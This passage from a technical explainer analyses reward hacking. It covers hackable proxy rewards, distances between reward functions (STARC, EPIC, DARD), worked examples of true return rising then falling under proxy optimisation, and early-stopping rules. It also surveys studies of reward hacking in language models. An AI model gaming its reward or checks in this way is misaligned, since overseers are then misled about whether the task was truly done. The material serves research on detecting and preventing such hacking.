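With the reward [1, 1, 1], tied policies differ by exchanging one room for another. The exchanges "attic for bedroom" and "attic for kitchen" are independent, so k = 2 and no non-trivial simplification exists.

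Each non-trivial simplification adds at least one independent difference, so one can simplify at most d − 1 times in a row before only the trivial simplification is left. The limit is one simplification in the two-state world, two for the robot, and 29 for the deterministic policies of an environment with ten states and four actions.

### Infinite sets with gaps

Some infinite sets of policies also allow a simplification, even though they contain arbitrarily similar policies. The last section gave one such set from the two-state world, and another set where the simplification fails. Both correspond to examples that Skalse and colleagues build from three policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks C < B < A, and the proxy ranks B and C equally, both below A.

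They print the same formula for both sets: A together with all mixtures of B and C. For the first set this makes sense, since the proxy ties all the mixtures and keeps them below A. The second formula must be a misprint, because the figure's caption describes two policies X and Y in the second set with

J₁(X) < J₁(Y) = J₂(Y) < J₂(X)

The proxy raises C's return to B's level and leaves the returns of A and B unchanged. X has a higher return under the proxy than under the true reward, so it must contain some of C. It must also contain some of A, since no mixture of B and C has a higher proxy return than B. The second set must therefore include mixtures of A and C.

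The policy π' from the last section is an example of X. The policies π10, π01 and π00 have true returns of 4, 1 and 0. π' has the same visit counts as a mixture of one tenth π10 and nine tenths π00, and it forms a reversed pair with π01.

The proxy can still be a simplification on a set that includes some mixtures of A and C. For example, it remains one if we add to the first set only those mixtures that contain more than a quarter of A. Their true returns are all above 1, so they rank above every mixture of B and C under both functions. The reversal requires policies that are slightly better than the tied ones under the proxy but worse than B under the true reward, and this set has none.

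### How fine can a finite set be?

Skalse has since written that the result for finite sets is unlikely to be very helpful in practice, because the partner reward function is essentially a slightly perturbed version of the original. This seems too harsh for the robot's eight policies, since the kitchen's reward can drop to zero. But the more finely the robot can vary its behaviour, the smaller the perturbation has to be.

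Suppose the robot can clean each room with a probability of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, r], so only the kitchen's reward may be wrong. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of r. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 1 − 1/n, returns 1 − 1/n under both rewards, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order if r is less than 1 − 1/n. Always cleaning the attic and also cleaning the bedroom with probability 1/n returns 1 + 1/n under both rewards, so the proxy ranks this policy and the kitchen policy in the wrong order if r is greater than 1 + 1/n. No other pair sets a tighter limit on r.

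| Smallest step in probability | Number of policies | Kitchen rewards that keep the pair unhackable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| 1/2 | 27 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1,331 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1/100 | 1,030,301 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

As the steps get smaller, the permitted range narrows toward the true value, and the finite case approaches the result for all stochastic policies. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so every program has a finite set of policies. Theorem 2 would still apply if the robot's computer stored probabilities to seven decimal places, but the proxy's reward for the kitchen would have to be correct to within one part in ten million.

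### Do deterministic policies help?

A designer might try to keep the policy set coarse by forbidding random choices. This works for the cleaning robot because it makes only one decision. If it instead cleans every day and its state records whether the date is odd or even, there are 64 deterministic policies. One cleans the attic on odd days and does nothing else, and another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives the attic policy a positive return and the kitchen policy zero, but the kitchen policy is better under the true reward [1, 1, 1]. The proxy was unhackable on the original eight policies but is hackable on these 64, even though they are all deterministic.

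A deterministic robot can vary its behaviour by using the date instead of a coin. If the state records the day of a 30-day month and all days count equally, the robot can choose how many days it cleans each room. The proxy's reward for the kitchen must then be within 1/30 of the true value, just as if the robot could choose probabilities in steps of 1/30. A detailed state lets deterministic policies vary their behaviour in many small steps, so ruling out randomness offers little protection in a rich environment.

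Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation. Limiting the set of policies won't help much unless it leaves clear gaps between them. Theorem 2 also doesn't show how to find a suitable proxy, because its proof starts from the true reward and rotates it until two policies tie. A designer who could do this would already have the true reward and could optimise it directly.

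The most realistic case is choosing from a short list, such as five finished policies. A rough proxy may then be good enough. If each policy's proxy return is within 0.1 of its true return, and the true returns are at least 0.2 apart, the proxy can't reverse the order of any pair. This guarantee covers only the choice among those five. If training produced them by optimising the same proxy, it searched a far larger set of policies, and all five may be poor under the true reward.

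## How can the disagreement between two rankings be measured?

Let the true reward be function C, [[0, 4], [0, 1]]. A proxy that gives 1.001 instead of 1 for staying in state 1 is hackable, and so is −C, which reverses every preference. When policies can randomise, nearly every proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is hardly informative. A designer who must choose between imperfect proxies needs to know how far each proxy's ranking is from the true one.

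### What a useful distance must do

A useful distance between two reward functions should be zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It should also bound how much true return the agent can lose by optimising the proxy reward.

One could instead train a policy on the proxy and measure its true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It is slow, and a poor result may be due to the training rather than the proxy. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

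The loss that the distance should bound is the regret. Suppose the agent switches from policy π to policy π' and its proxy return J₂ doesn't fall. The regret is the true return it gives up, J₁(π) − J₁(π'). *STARC* considers the largest regret over all such pairs, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns:

worst-case regret = max [J₁(π) − J₁(π')] / [max J₁ − min J₁], over all pairs with J₂(π') ≥ J₂(π)

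With C as the true reward and [[0, 4], [0, 0]] as the proxy, the worst switch is from π11 to the policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.4 and always goes back to it from state 1. Both policies have a proxy return of 2, but the true return falls from 3.5 to 2. True returns range from 0 to 4, so the worst-case regret is this drop of 1.5 divided by 4, or 37.5 percent.

Unlike the definition of hackability, worst-case regret also counts switches between policies that the proxy ranks equally. A trivial proxy ranks all policies equally, so it allows a switch from the best policy to the worst, and its worst-case regret is 100 percent.

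### Three steps to a distance

By the equivalence theorem, two reward functions rank policies the same way when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. A STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance removes these differences before measuring how far apart the two functions are.

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward function R with a standard version c(R). The map c must be linear, and it must send two functions to the same version exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
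2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. The size may be the square root of the sum of squared rewards, or another norm, such as the gap between the highest and lowest returns.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two results.

There are several ways to do the first step. Skalse and Abate choose the version with the smallest sum of squares. With the same measure of size throughout, written ‖·‖, their distance is

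d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The factor of a half keeps it between 0 and 1. Another choice, value-adjusted levelling or VAL, takes any fixed policy and uses its expected future reward from each state, V(s), as the potential:

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γ · V(S')]

Averaging over the next state S' removes redistribution, and the two V terms remove shaping. The distance is zero exactly when the two rankings agree, whatever choices are made.

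### The angle in the two-state world

The version with the smallest sum of squares is the projection of the reward vector onto the plane of visit counts. Any part of the vector at right angles to the plane adds the same amount to every policy's return. In the two-state world, shaping can add or remove exactly that part, and the vector is shortest without it.

Write C as the vector (0, 4, 0, 1), in the order R(0,0), R(0,1), R(1,0), R(1,1). Two directions span the plane, the changes in visit counts from π00 to π01 and from π00 to π10:

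u = (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1) and v = (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)

The projection has the form a·u + b·v, and it must give the same differences in return as C, which are 1 along u and 4 along v. Since u·u = 1.5, u·v = 0.5 and v·v = 3.5, this means

1.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + 3.5b = 4

so a = 0.3 and b = 1.1. The table gives the projection of C and of three other reward functions, found in the same way.

| Reward function | Projection | Squared length |
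|---|---|---|
| true [[0, 4], [0, 1]] | (−1.8, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3) | 4.7 |
| proxy [[0, 4], [0, 0]] | (−1.6, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4) | 4.8 |
| true [[0, 2], [0, 1]] | (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| proxy [[0, 2], [0, 0]] | (−0.8, 0.6, 0.4, −0.2) | 1.2 |

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the first pair this is 4.4/√(4.7 · 4.8) = 0.926, an angle of about 22 degrees. For the second it is 1/√(1.5 · 1.2) = 0.745, or about 42 degrees. Both proxies omit a reward of 1 for staying in state 1, but that reward is a larger part of the true reward in the second pair. The two proxies differ only by a positive scale factor.

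In the earlier drawing of the plane, the arrows for the first pair, (1, 4) and (0, 4), are only 14 degrees apart. The drawing distorts angles because u and v differ in length and are not quite perpendicular, but it still correctly shows which policies tie and the order in which the rankings follow one another.

Two normalised vectors at an angle θ are 2·sin(θ/2) apart, so d = sin(θ/2). The distance is 0.19 for the first pair and 0.36 for the second. The proxy that gives 1.001 for staying is about 0.02 degrees from C. −C is 180 degrees from C, at the maximum distance of 1.

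The angle, which Karwowski and colleagues also use to decide when to stop training, obeys the triangle inequality, so it is useful for checking a series of revisions. In the earlier series, the angle is 12.6 degrees from function A, [[0, 2], [0, 1]], to B, [[0, 3], [0, 1]], and 7.1 degrees from B to C. A designer who had checked only these two steps would know that C is at most 19.7 degrees from A, which is the actual angle in this case.

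### Bounds in both directions

*STARC* proves that for every distance built in these three steps there are positive constants L and U such that, for any non-trivial true reward,

L · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · d

The constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the two reward functions. The worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

If two reward functions never differ by more than ε, a policy's returns under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). A switch of policy that doesn't lower the return under one function can therefore lower it under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), because each of the two policies contributes at most ε/(1 − γ). Applying this to the normalised functions and then undoing the normalisation gives the upper bound.

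The lower bound comes from policies that tie under the proxy, which lie on a line perpendicular to the proxy's projection in the plane. Moving along this line changes the true return by the distance moved, times the length of the true reward's projection, times the sine of the angle between the two projections. For the first pair, the longest such segment inside the quadrilateral of policies runs from π11 to the policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.4, and its length is 1.84. The true reward's projection has length 2.17 and the sine of the angle is 0.377, so the change in true return is 1.5, which equals the loss found above. In larger environments, the set of visit counts always contains a small ball, so it always contains a segment of tied policies.

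The second pair also has a largest loss of 1.5, but its true returns range only from 0 to 2.5. Its worst-case regret is therefore 60 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the first pair.

Any two distances that satisfy both bounds are within constant factors of each other. *STARC* concludes that it provides "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. That is true up to those constants, but the constants can matter. For the first pair, VAL gives an angle of 14 degrees if its fixed policy is π00, and 23 degrees if the policy chooses actions with equal probability. Theory alone doesn't determine which choice predicts regret best, and a distance of 0.19 doesn't correspond to the same amount of regret in every environment.

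### Why EPIC and DARD guarantee less

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which they believed to be the first way to compare reward functions numerically without training a policy. It replaces each reward with

R(s,a,s') + E[γ · R(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γ · R(S,A,S')]

where S, A and S' are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. The averages cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen distribution of transitions and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. When the distributions match, this equals the last two steps of a STARC distance that uses squared rewards. The difference lies in the first step, which removes shaping but not redistribution.

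EPIC can assign a large distance to two reward functions that always rank policies the same way. Suppose one function gives 1 when taking action 0 in state 0 leads back to state 0, and 0.1 when it leads to state 1. A second function swaps these two amounts, and both give zero for everything else. In any environment with these two states, both functions reward only action 0 in state 0, so they rank all policies the same way. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.5, their EPIC distance is 0.74, slightly more than the 0.71 between uncorrelated functions.

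The opposite error, a small distance between reward functions that disagree, is worse. Suppose C and −C both receive the impossible bonus from the earlier example, 100 for choosing action 0 in state 0 and landing in state 1. The resulting reward functions still rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is only 0.04. A larger bonus would bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero. *STARC* proves that both errors are general.

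EPIC does have a regret bound of its own. If each function's optimal policy is in use, the true return lost by following the proxy's is at most

16K · ‖R₁‖ · d / (1 − γ)

where K depends on how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. In the two-state world, with all eight conceivable transitions weighted equally, K is 8 and the bound is 256 · ‖R₁‖ · d. *STARC* extends a bound of this form to suboptimal policies, but it still measures the loss against the size of the reward function, not the range of returns. In the example with the bonus of 100, the function is large while the returns differ by at most 4, so the bound says almost nothing.

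Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to depend on the transitions, because an agent may end up in a different environment from the one it trained in. They also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, they argue, all policies have the same return and the regret is always zero. Hackability concerns one fixed environment, so a STARC distance fits it better.

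EPIC also has a practical problem with reward functions learned from data. It evaluates them on transitions such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where their values are arbitrary because the training data contained nothing similar. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment instead of from a fixed distribution.

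DARD comes with no regret bound, and one of its terms can still involve impossible transitions. *STARC* gives an example with three states in a cycle, where every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions give zero for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies tie under both functions, but the DARD distance between the functions is positive.

### How well do the distances predict regret?

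To compare the distances, *STARC* generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each, it drew 16 pairs of random reward functions and moved from the first function of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons. Without the intermediate functions, nearly all comparisons would have been between unrelated rewards. For each comparison, *STARC* measured the regret of following one function's optimal policy under the other, averaged over both directions. It then correlated this regret with 223 measures. The versions below all use the square root of the sum of squares for both size and distance.

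| First step | Normalised? | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.304 |
| none | yes | 0.618 |
| EPIC | yes | 0.778 |
| DARD | yes | 0.782 |
| VAL | yes | 0.856 |
| VAL | no | 0.146 |

VAL is the only first step in the table that meets the STARC definition, and eight of the ten best measures used it. But the choice of norm mattered almost as much. Scores for normalised VAL distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although in theory these distances are all equivalent up to constants. With better norms, DARD reached 0.861, slightly above VAL's figure in the table. The best measure, at 0.876, removed shaping but not redistribution, so it wasn't a STARC distance.

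The test also measured regret only between optimal policies, while the theory's bounds cover all pairs of policies. The random rewards varied independently with the next state, even for impossible transitions, which probably favours a method that removes redistribution.

Wulfe and colleagues tested learned rewards in two simulated environments, one where an agent avoids bouncing balls and a robot-arm task called Reacher. In Reacher, a policy trained on a reward function fitted directly to known rewards earned 82.3 on average, while one trained on a function learned from preferences earned 32.8. EPIC nevertheless gave the preference-based function a smaller distance from the true reward, 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based function and 0.050 for the fitted one. DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions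 all have nearly equal rewards, as in robotics with short time steps, because noise in the reward function then dominates.

### What the calculation requires

Computing a STARC distance exactly requires both reward functions and the transition function. In small environments, this takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In larger ones, VAL can be estimated from samples alone, by training a neural network to estimate the fixed policy's values and averaging over sampled next states. The norms can be estimated from random transitions.

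*STARC* tried this in Reacher, which has continuous states, on a scale where equivalent reward functions are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the shaped version is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should have been 0. *STARC* attributes the excess to noise, which always adds to the distance. Such an estimate can help to choose between proxies, but it can't guarantee that any of them is safe.

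Sampling is harder when the data cover few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, adapt EPIC to such data by adding further averages to its first step. They avoid STARC distances because estimating value functions can take about as much computation as training a policy, and direct comparison was supposed to make that training unnecessary. In tests that included the strategy game StarCraft II, their distance grouped reward functions inferred from the same agent better than earlier distances did. This is useful for classifying behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the distance predicts regret.

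The right measure also depends on what the reward function is for. When a learned reward will be used to score individual runs rather than to train a policy, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the largest error in return over all possible runs.

The need for the true reward is harder to avoid. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for data sets that contain the true rewards, which are mostly benchmarks. The distances are also useful in theoretical work, where nobody has to know the true reward. Skalse and Abate, using their distance, found that very mild errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

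When it is practical to evaluate the true reward only a limited number of times, Gleave and colleagues suggest using those evaluations to fit a stand-in. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality guarantees that any other function's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in. When the true reward can't be evaluated at all, they suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. But methods trained on the same biased data could all make the same mistake.

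## When does optimising a hackable proxy lower the true reward?

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. We can say that a training run hacks the proxy if it makes such a change, which it may never do. Whether it does depends on where training starts, which route it takes and where it stops, which are not part of the definition of hackability.

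In the simplified boat race, the proxy rewards every change of state. An agent that starts at π11 and improves its proxy return moves along the side of the quadrilateral to π10, and its true return falls from 1.5 to 1. If the agent instead starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5 and becomes steadily more likely to change state, equally so in both states, it also ends at π10. Its proxy return rises from 1 to 2, but its true return stays at 1. Both runs have the same reward functions and final policy, but the agent hacks the proxy only in the first.

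Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five (cited by Skalse and colleagues). The proxies in all nine settings were probably hackable, since nearly every imperfect proxy is.

### A rise and a fall by hand

Optimising a hackable proxy often raises the true return at first and then lowers it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

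Let the true reward be [[0, 2], [0, 1]] and the proxy [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which omits the reward for staying in state 1. The true returns of π00, π01, π10 and π11 are 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, and the proxy returns are 0, 0, 2 and 1. Training starts at the policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5, whose four visit counts are all 0.5. It then follows the steepest ascent of the proxy, always changing the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance.

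Inside the quadrilateral, this direction is the proxy's projection onto the plane of visit counts, (−0.8, 0.6, 0.4, −0.2). After a distance proportional to t, the counts are

F(0,0) = 0.5 − 0.8t, F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.6t, F(1,0) = 0.5 + 0.4t, F(1,1) = 0.5 − 0.2t

F(0,0) is the first count to reach zero, at t = 0.625. The other three are then 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375. The policy at this point always leaves state 0, and leaves state 1 with probability 2/3. So far the proxy return has risen from 1 to 1.75 and the true return from 1.5 to 2.125.

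The path has reached the side between π10 and π11, where the agent never stays in state 0. It can now make more moves from state 0 to state 1 only by returning to state 0 more often, which means leaving state 1, where staying earns the omitted reward. As training follows the side to π10, F(0,1) rises from 0.875 to 1 and F(1,1) falls from 0.375 to 0. The proxy return rises by 0.25, to 2. The true return gains the same 0.25 from the extra moves but loses 0.375 because the agent stays in state 1 less, so it falls to 2.

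The fall is small, and the agent still ends with a higher true return than it started with. The agent loses more by turning the wrong way at the side. The best policy under the true reward, π11, is at the other end, with a return of 2.5.

### Why a boundary causes the turn

Karwowski and colleagues explain why optimising a proxy can raise the true return at first. While the optimisation path is inside the polytope of visit counts, it runs parallel to the proxy's projection. If the angle between that projection and the true reward's projection is less than 90 degrees, every step in that direction also raises the true return. A run that starts in the interior therefore raises the true return at first, even if the angle is only just under 90 degrees.

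At a boundary, some action's visit count has reached zero and can't fall further. Steepest ascent then continues along the boundary, in the direction closest to the proxy's. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's projection, the true return starts to fall.

In the two-state world, the proxy's projection is 29 degrees from the perpendicular to the side between π10 and π11. The true reward's projection is 42 degrees from the proxy's, and lies beyond that perpendicular. If it were less than 29 degrees away, the true return couldn't fall on this side. The table follows the same path for this true reward and two others. (Multiplying the proxy by two to get [[0, 4], [0, 0]] would not change the path.)

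| Reward function | Angle from proxy | At the start | On reaching the side | At π10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proxy [[0, 2], [0, 0]] | 0° | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| true [[0, 2], [0, 1]] | 42° | 1.5 | 2.125 | 2 |
| true [[0, 4], [0, 1]] | 22° | 2.5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| true [[0, 4], [0, −3]] | 42°, on the other side | 0.5 | 2.375 | 4 |

Each of the three true rewards is hackable with respect to the proxy, but optimising the proxy in this run lowers only the first. The last is as far from the proxy as the first, but it penalises staying in state 1, so an agent that leaves state 1 more often scores higher on it.

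In a larger environment, the path meets one boundary after another and may change direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, so each new direction makes at least as large an angle with the proxy's direction as the last one did. A larger angle leaves more room for the path to lower the true return, so they expect falls to become more likely as optimisation continues. With three or more dimensions, the true return can also fall along one boundary and rise again along the next.

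### How often does the true return fall?

To estimate this, Karwowski and colleagues used four kinds of environment:

- square grids, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14;
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent next to the edge slips with probability 0.5;
- environments with random transitions and between 2 and 512 states;
- trees in which half of the leaves lead back to the root.

In each environment they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by interpolating in steps between the two. They then used two methods to compute policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. One added a bonus for randomness to the proxy and gradually reduced it, and the other made the agent increasingly likely to choose the actions with the highest proxy value. Both methods start with nearly random behaviour and end with a policy that is optimal for the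 proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. They write in their introduction that this happens "with high probability", which seems too strong for 19.3 percent. Their later description, common but not universal, fits better. The percentage also depends on how they sampled the proxies. They used random rewards, which are unlike the ones people write. Proxies close to the true reward rarely cause a fall, so a different mix of distances from the true reward would have given a different percentage.

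They measured the size of a fall as the highest true return on the path minus the final true return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. In the worked example this is 0.125/2.5, or 5 percent. The sizes were roughly exponentially distributed, with many small falls and a few large ones. In follow-up experiments on random environments that varied only the number of states, the average drop was around 2 to 3 percent and didn't change noticeably with that number.

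Of the factors the experiments varied one at a time, the angle between the two reward functions had the strongest correlation with the size of the fall in true reward, at 0.29. Closer proxies also reached their turning point later. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards had slightly larger falls (correlation 0.07). The number of actions had a statistically clear effect, which Karwowski and colleagues call surprisingly significant, but with a correlation of −0.06 it explains almost none of the variation.

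These experiments leave out much of what happens in practice. The methods computed policies from a complete description of the environment, so they involved no noise from trial-and-error learning and no neural network that might generalise badly.

### Stopping before the turn

If a designer knows that the true reward is at most some angle θ from the proxy, there is a point up to which training can't lower the true return. Suppose a step goes in a direction at an angle φ from the proxy's projection. The true reward's projection could be up to φ + θ from that direction, and the true return can fall only if this is more than 90 degrees. That is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The designer can observe cos φ, because it is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, as a share of the most that any direction could give. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose to stop as soon as

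(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's projection)

(Their printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary it implements is correct.)

In the two-state world, proxy return rises at the maximum rate along the first part of the path and at 49 percent of that rate along the second. With a bound of 42 degrees, the threshold sin θ is 0.67, so the rule stops training when the path reaches the side, at a true return of 2.125. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25 degrees would use a threshold of 0.42 and let training continue to π10.

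The rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst case, because the gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. But it protects against every true reward within the angle, and further training may not lower most of them. If the true reward is [[0, 4], [0, −3]], the same bound of 42 degrees stops training at a return of 2.375, although continuing would have reached the optimum of 4.

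In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost a considerable amount of true reward. The table shows how much it lost when the first method, with the bonus for randomness, computed the policies.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| tree | 20% | 10% |
| grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
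| grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In about 80 percent of the cases, the true return would not have fallen, so stopping early could only do harm. In the rest, stopping early still often lost more than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these remaining cases, which gives an average loss of 39 percent when the fall is close to zero. The average loss reaches zero only when the fall is about a fifth of the whole range of true returns, and the fall in the worked example is far smaller. They recommend the rule for situations in which avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right given these figures.

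A less wasteful option is to gather more information about the true reward when the stopping rule is triggered, for example from expert judgements, and then continue training with a better proxy and a smaller angle. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the designer can repeat this until the angle shrinks towards zero, training ends at the true optimum. In the worked example, the path would turn towards π11 if the proxy's reward for staying in state 1 were more than a third of its reward for moving, since π10 and π11 tie at a third.

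### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had earlier reached a much more alarming conclusion about omitted rewards. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a human's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise together. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

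If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one further and spend the resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily bad for the human, since the included attributes may be worth more. But the human's utility eventually falls below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a further condition holds. The condition is roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for their guarantee to hold for every incomplete proxy.

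They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. Moving resources to the first two at first helps, and utility peaks at 20 when all four are 5. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1, the others are 0, and utility is 14.1, less than at the start. (These numbers assume that no attribute can be negative. The example fits the model only in that range, since squares rise again below zero.)

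In the two-state world, a move from state 0 to state 1 is always worth the same amount, and the true return changes direction because the path hits a boundary. In the recommender, it changes direction because the system must give up more diversity for each extra unit of revenue as revenue grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, marginal resource use never falls below some positive amount, and each attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource use falls towards zero as the attribute grows. A NeurIPS reviewer called the separability assumption incredibly strong and noted that the paper had no empirical results.

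Hackability means that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, though the difference may be tiny and the policies may be far from any that training would reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the outcome of complete optimisation, whatever route it takes, and shows that this outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The theorem needs stronger assumptions. In a finite environment with discounting, the true return can't fall below that of the worst policy. And with linear returns, a proxy that leaves something out may still lead to the true optimum, as [[0, 4], [0, 0]] does when the true reward is [[0, 4], [0, 1]].

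*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) obtains a related result by measuring how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward does worse than one that knows nothing about the true reward. But with any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

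Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave the attributes the proxy omits as they are, or the human could keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated revision in simulated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from a reward model fitted to human preferences. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Overoptimisation shrank each round as the proxy improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

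### Predicting the turn in language models

For language models, the proxy is often a learned score for whole answers. It can be optimised without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and generating more answers makes the optimisation stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, under certain conditions on how the distribution of answers changes. It also provides a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best strength, a search that is much easier with a single turning point than on a polytope with many boundaries.

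The true reward can still change in several ways as the proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Which occurs depends on the errors in the proxy. If the proxy is always too high by the same amount, it ranks all answers correctly and does no harm. Very large errors on rare answers are much worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result that as the tails of the error distribution get heavier, further optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring answers are increasingly those with the largest errors.

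One way to detect when the true reward starts to fall during training is to track its correlation with the proxy reward over a moving window, as *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes for legal reasoning models. The correlation should stay close to 1 while the proxy is sound and drift towards zero or below when the proxy stops being useful. In the worked example, it would be positive until the path reached the side and negative afterwards. Like most such tools, this method requires measuring the true reward during training.

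Other work tries to date the onset of hacking, which isn't quite the same as the turning point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained on scores from a written list of criteria, where the scoring has a known bias. It places the onset at the first step where the gap between the biased score and a clean one has passed a threshold, and so has the frequency of the shortcut that the bias rewards. The onset came early for biases towards a certain tone or vocabulary, and later for a bias towards self-praise. By this measure, hacking can begin while the true reward is still rising, because a gap opens as soon as the proxy rises faster.

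*SimHack* (2026) found that when a model starts hacking depends on the training set-up and chance, as well as its initial tendency to hack. It therefore simulates how the model's behaviour would develop under a given set-up, and predicts a distribution of onset times before training begins. The median error was 11.3 percent, and the predictions were more accurate than those based on five actual training runs with the same set-up. They also remained accurate for model sizes and learning rates that were new to the simulator. Hacking started earlier with more attempts per prompt, and when prompts were ordered from easy to hard. Changes to the training data based on the predictions delayed the onset by 96.6 percent.

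*SimHack* thus offers a forecast that has been tested on language models but has no guarantee, and it predicts when hacking becomes detectable, not when the true reward peaks. The rule based on the angle does have a guarantee, but its published tests cover only environments with up to a few hundred states. It seems not to have been tested on a large language model, where each state would be a whole passage of text and there is no obvious way to bound the angle.

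## Is the definition too strict, and what has been proposed instead?

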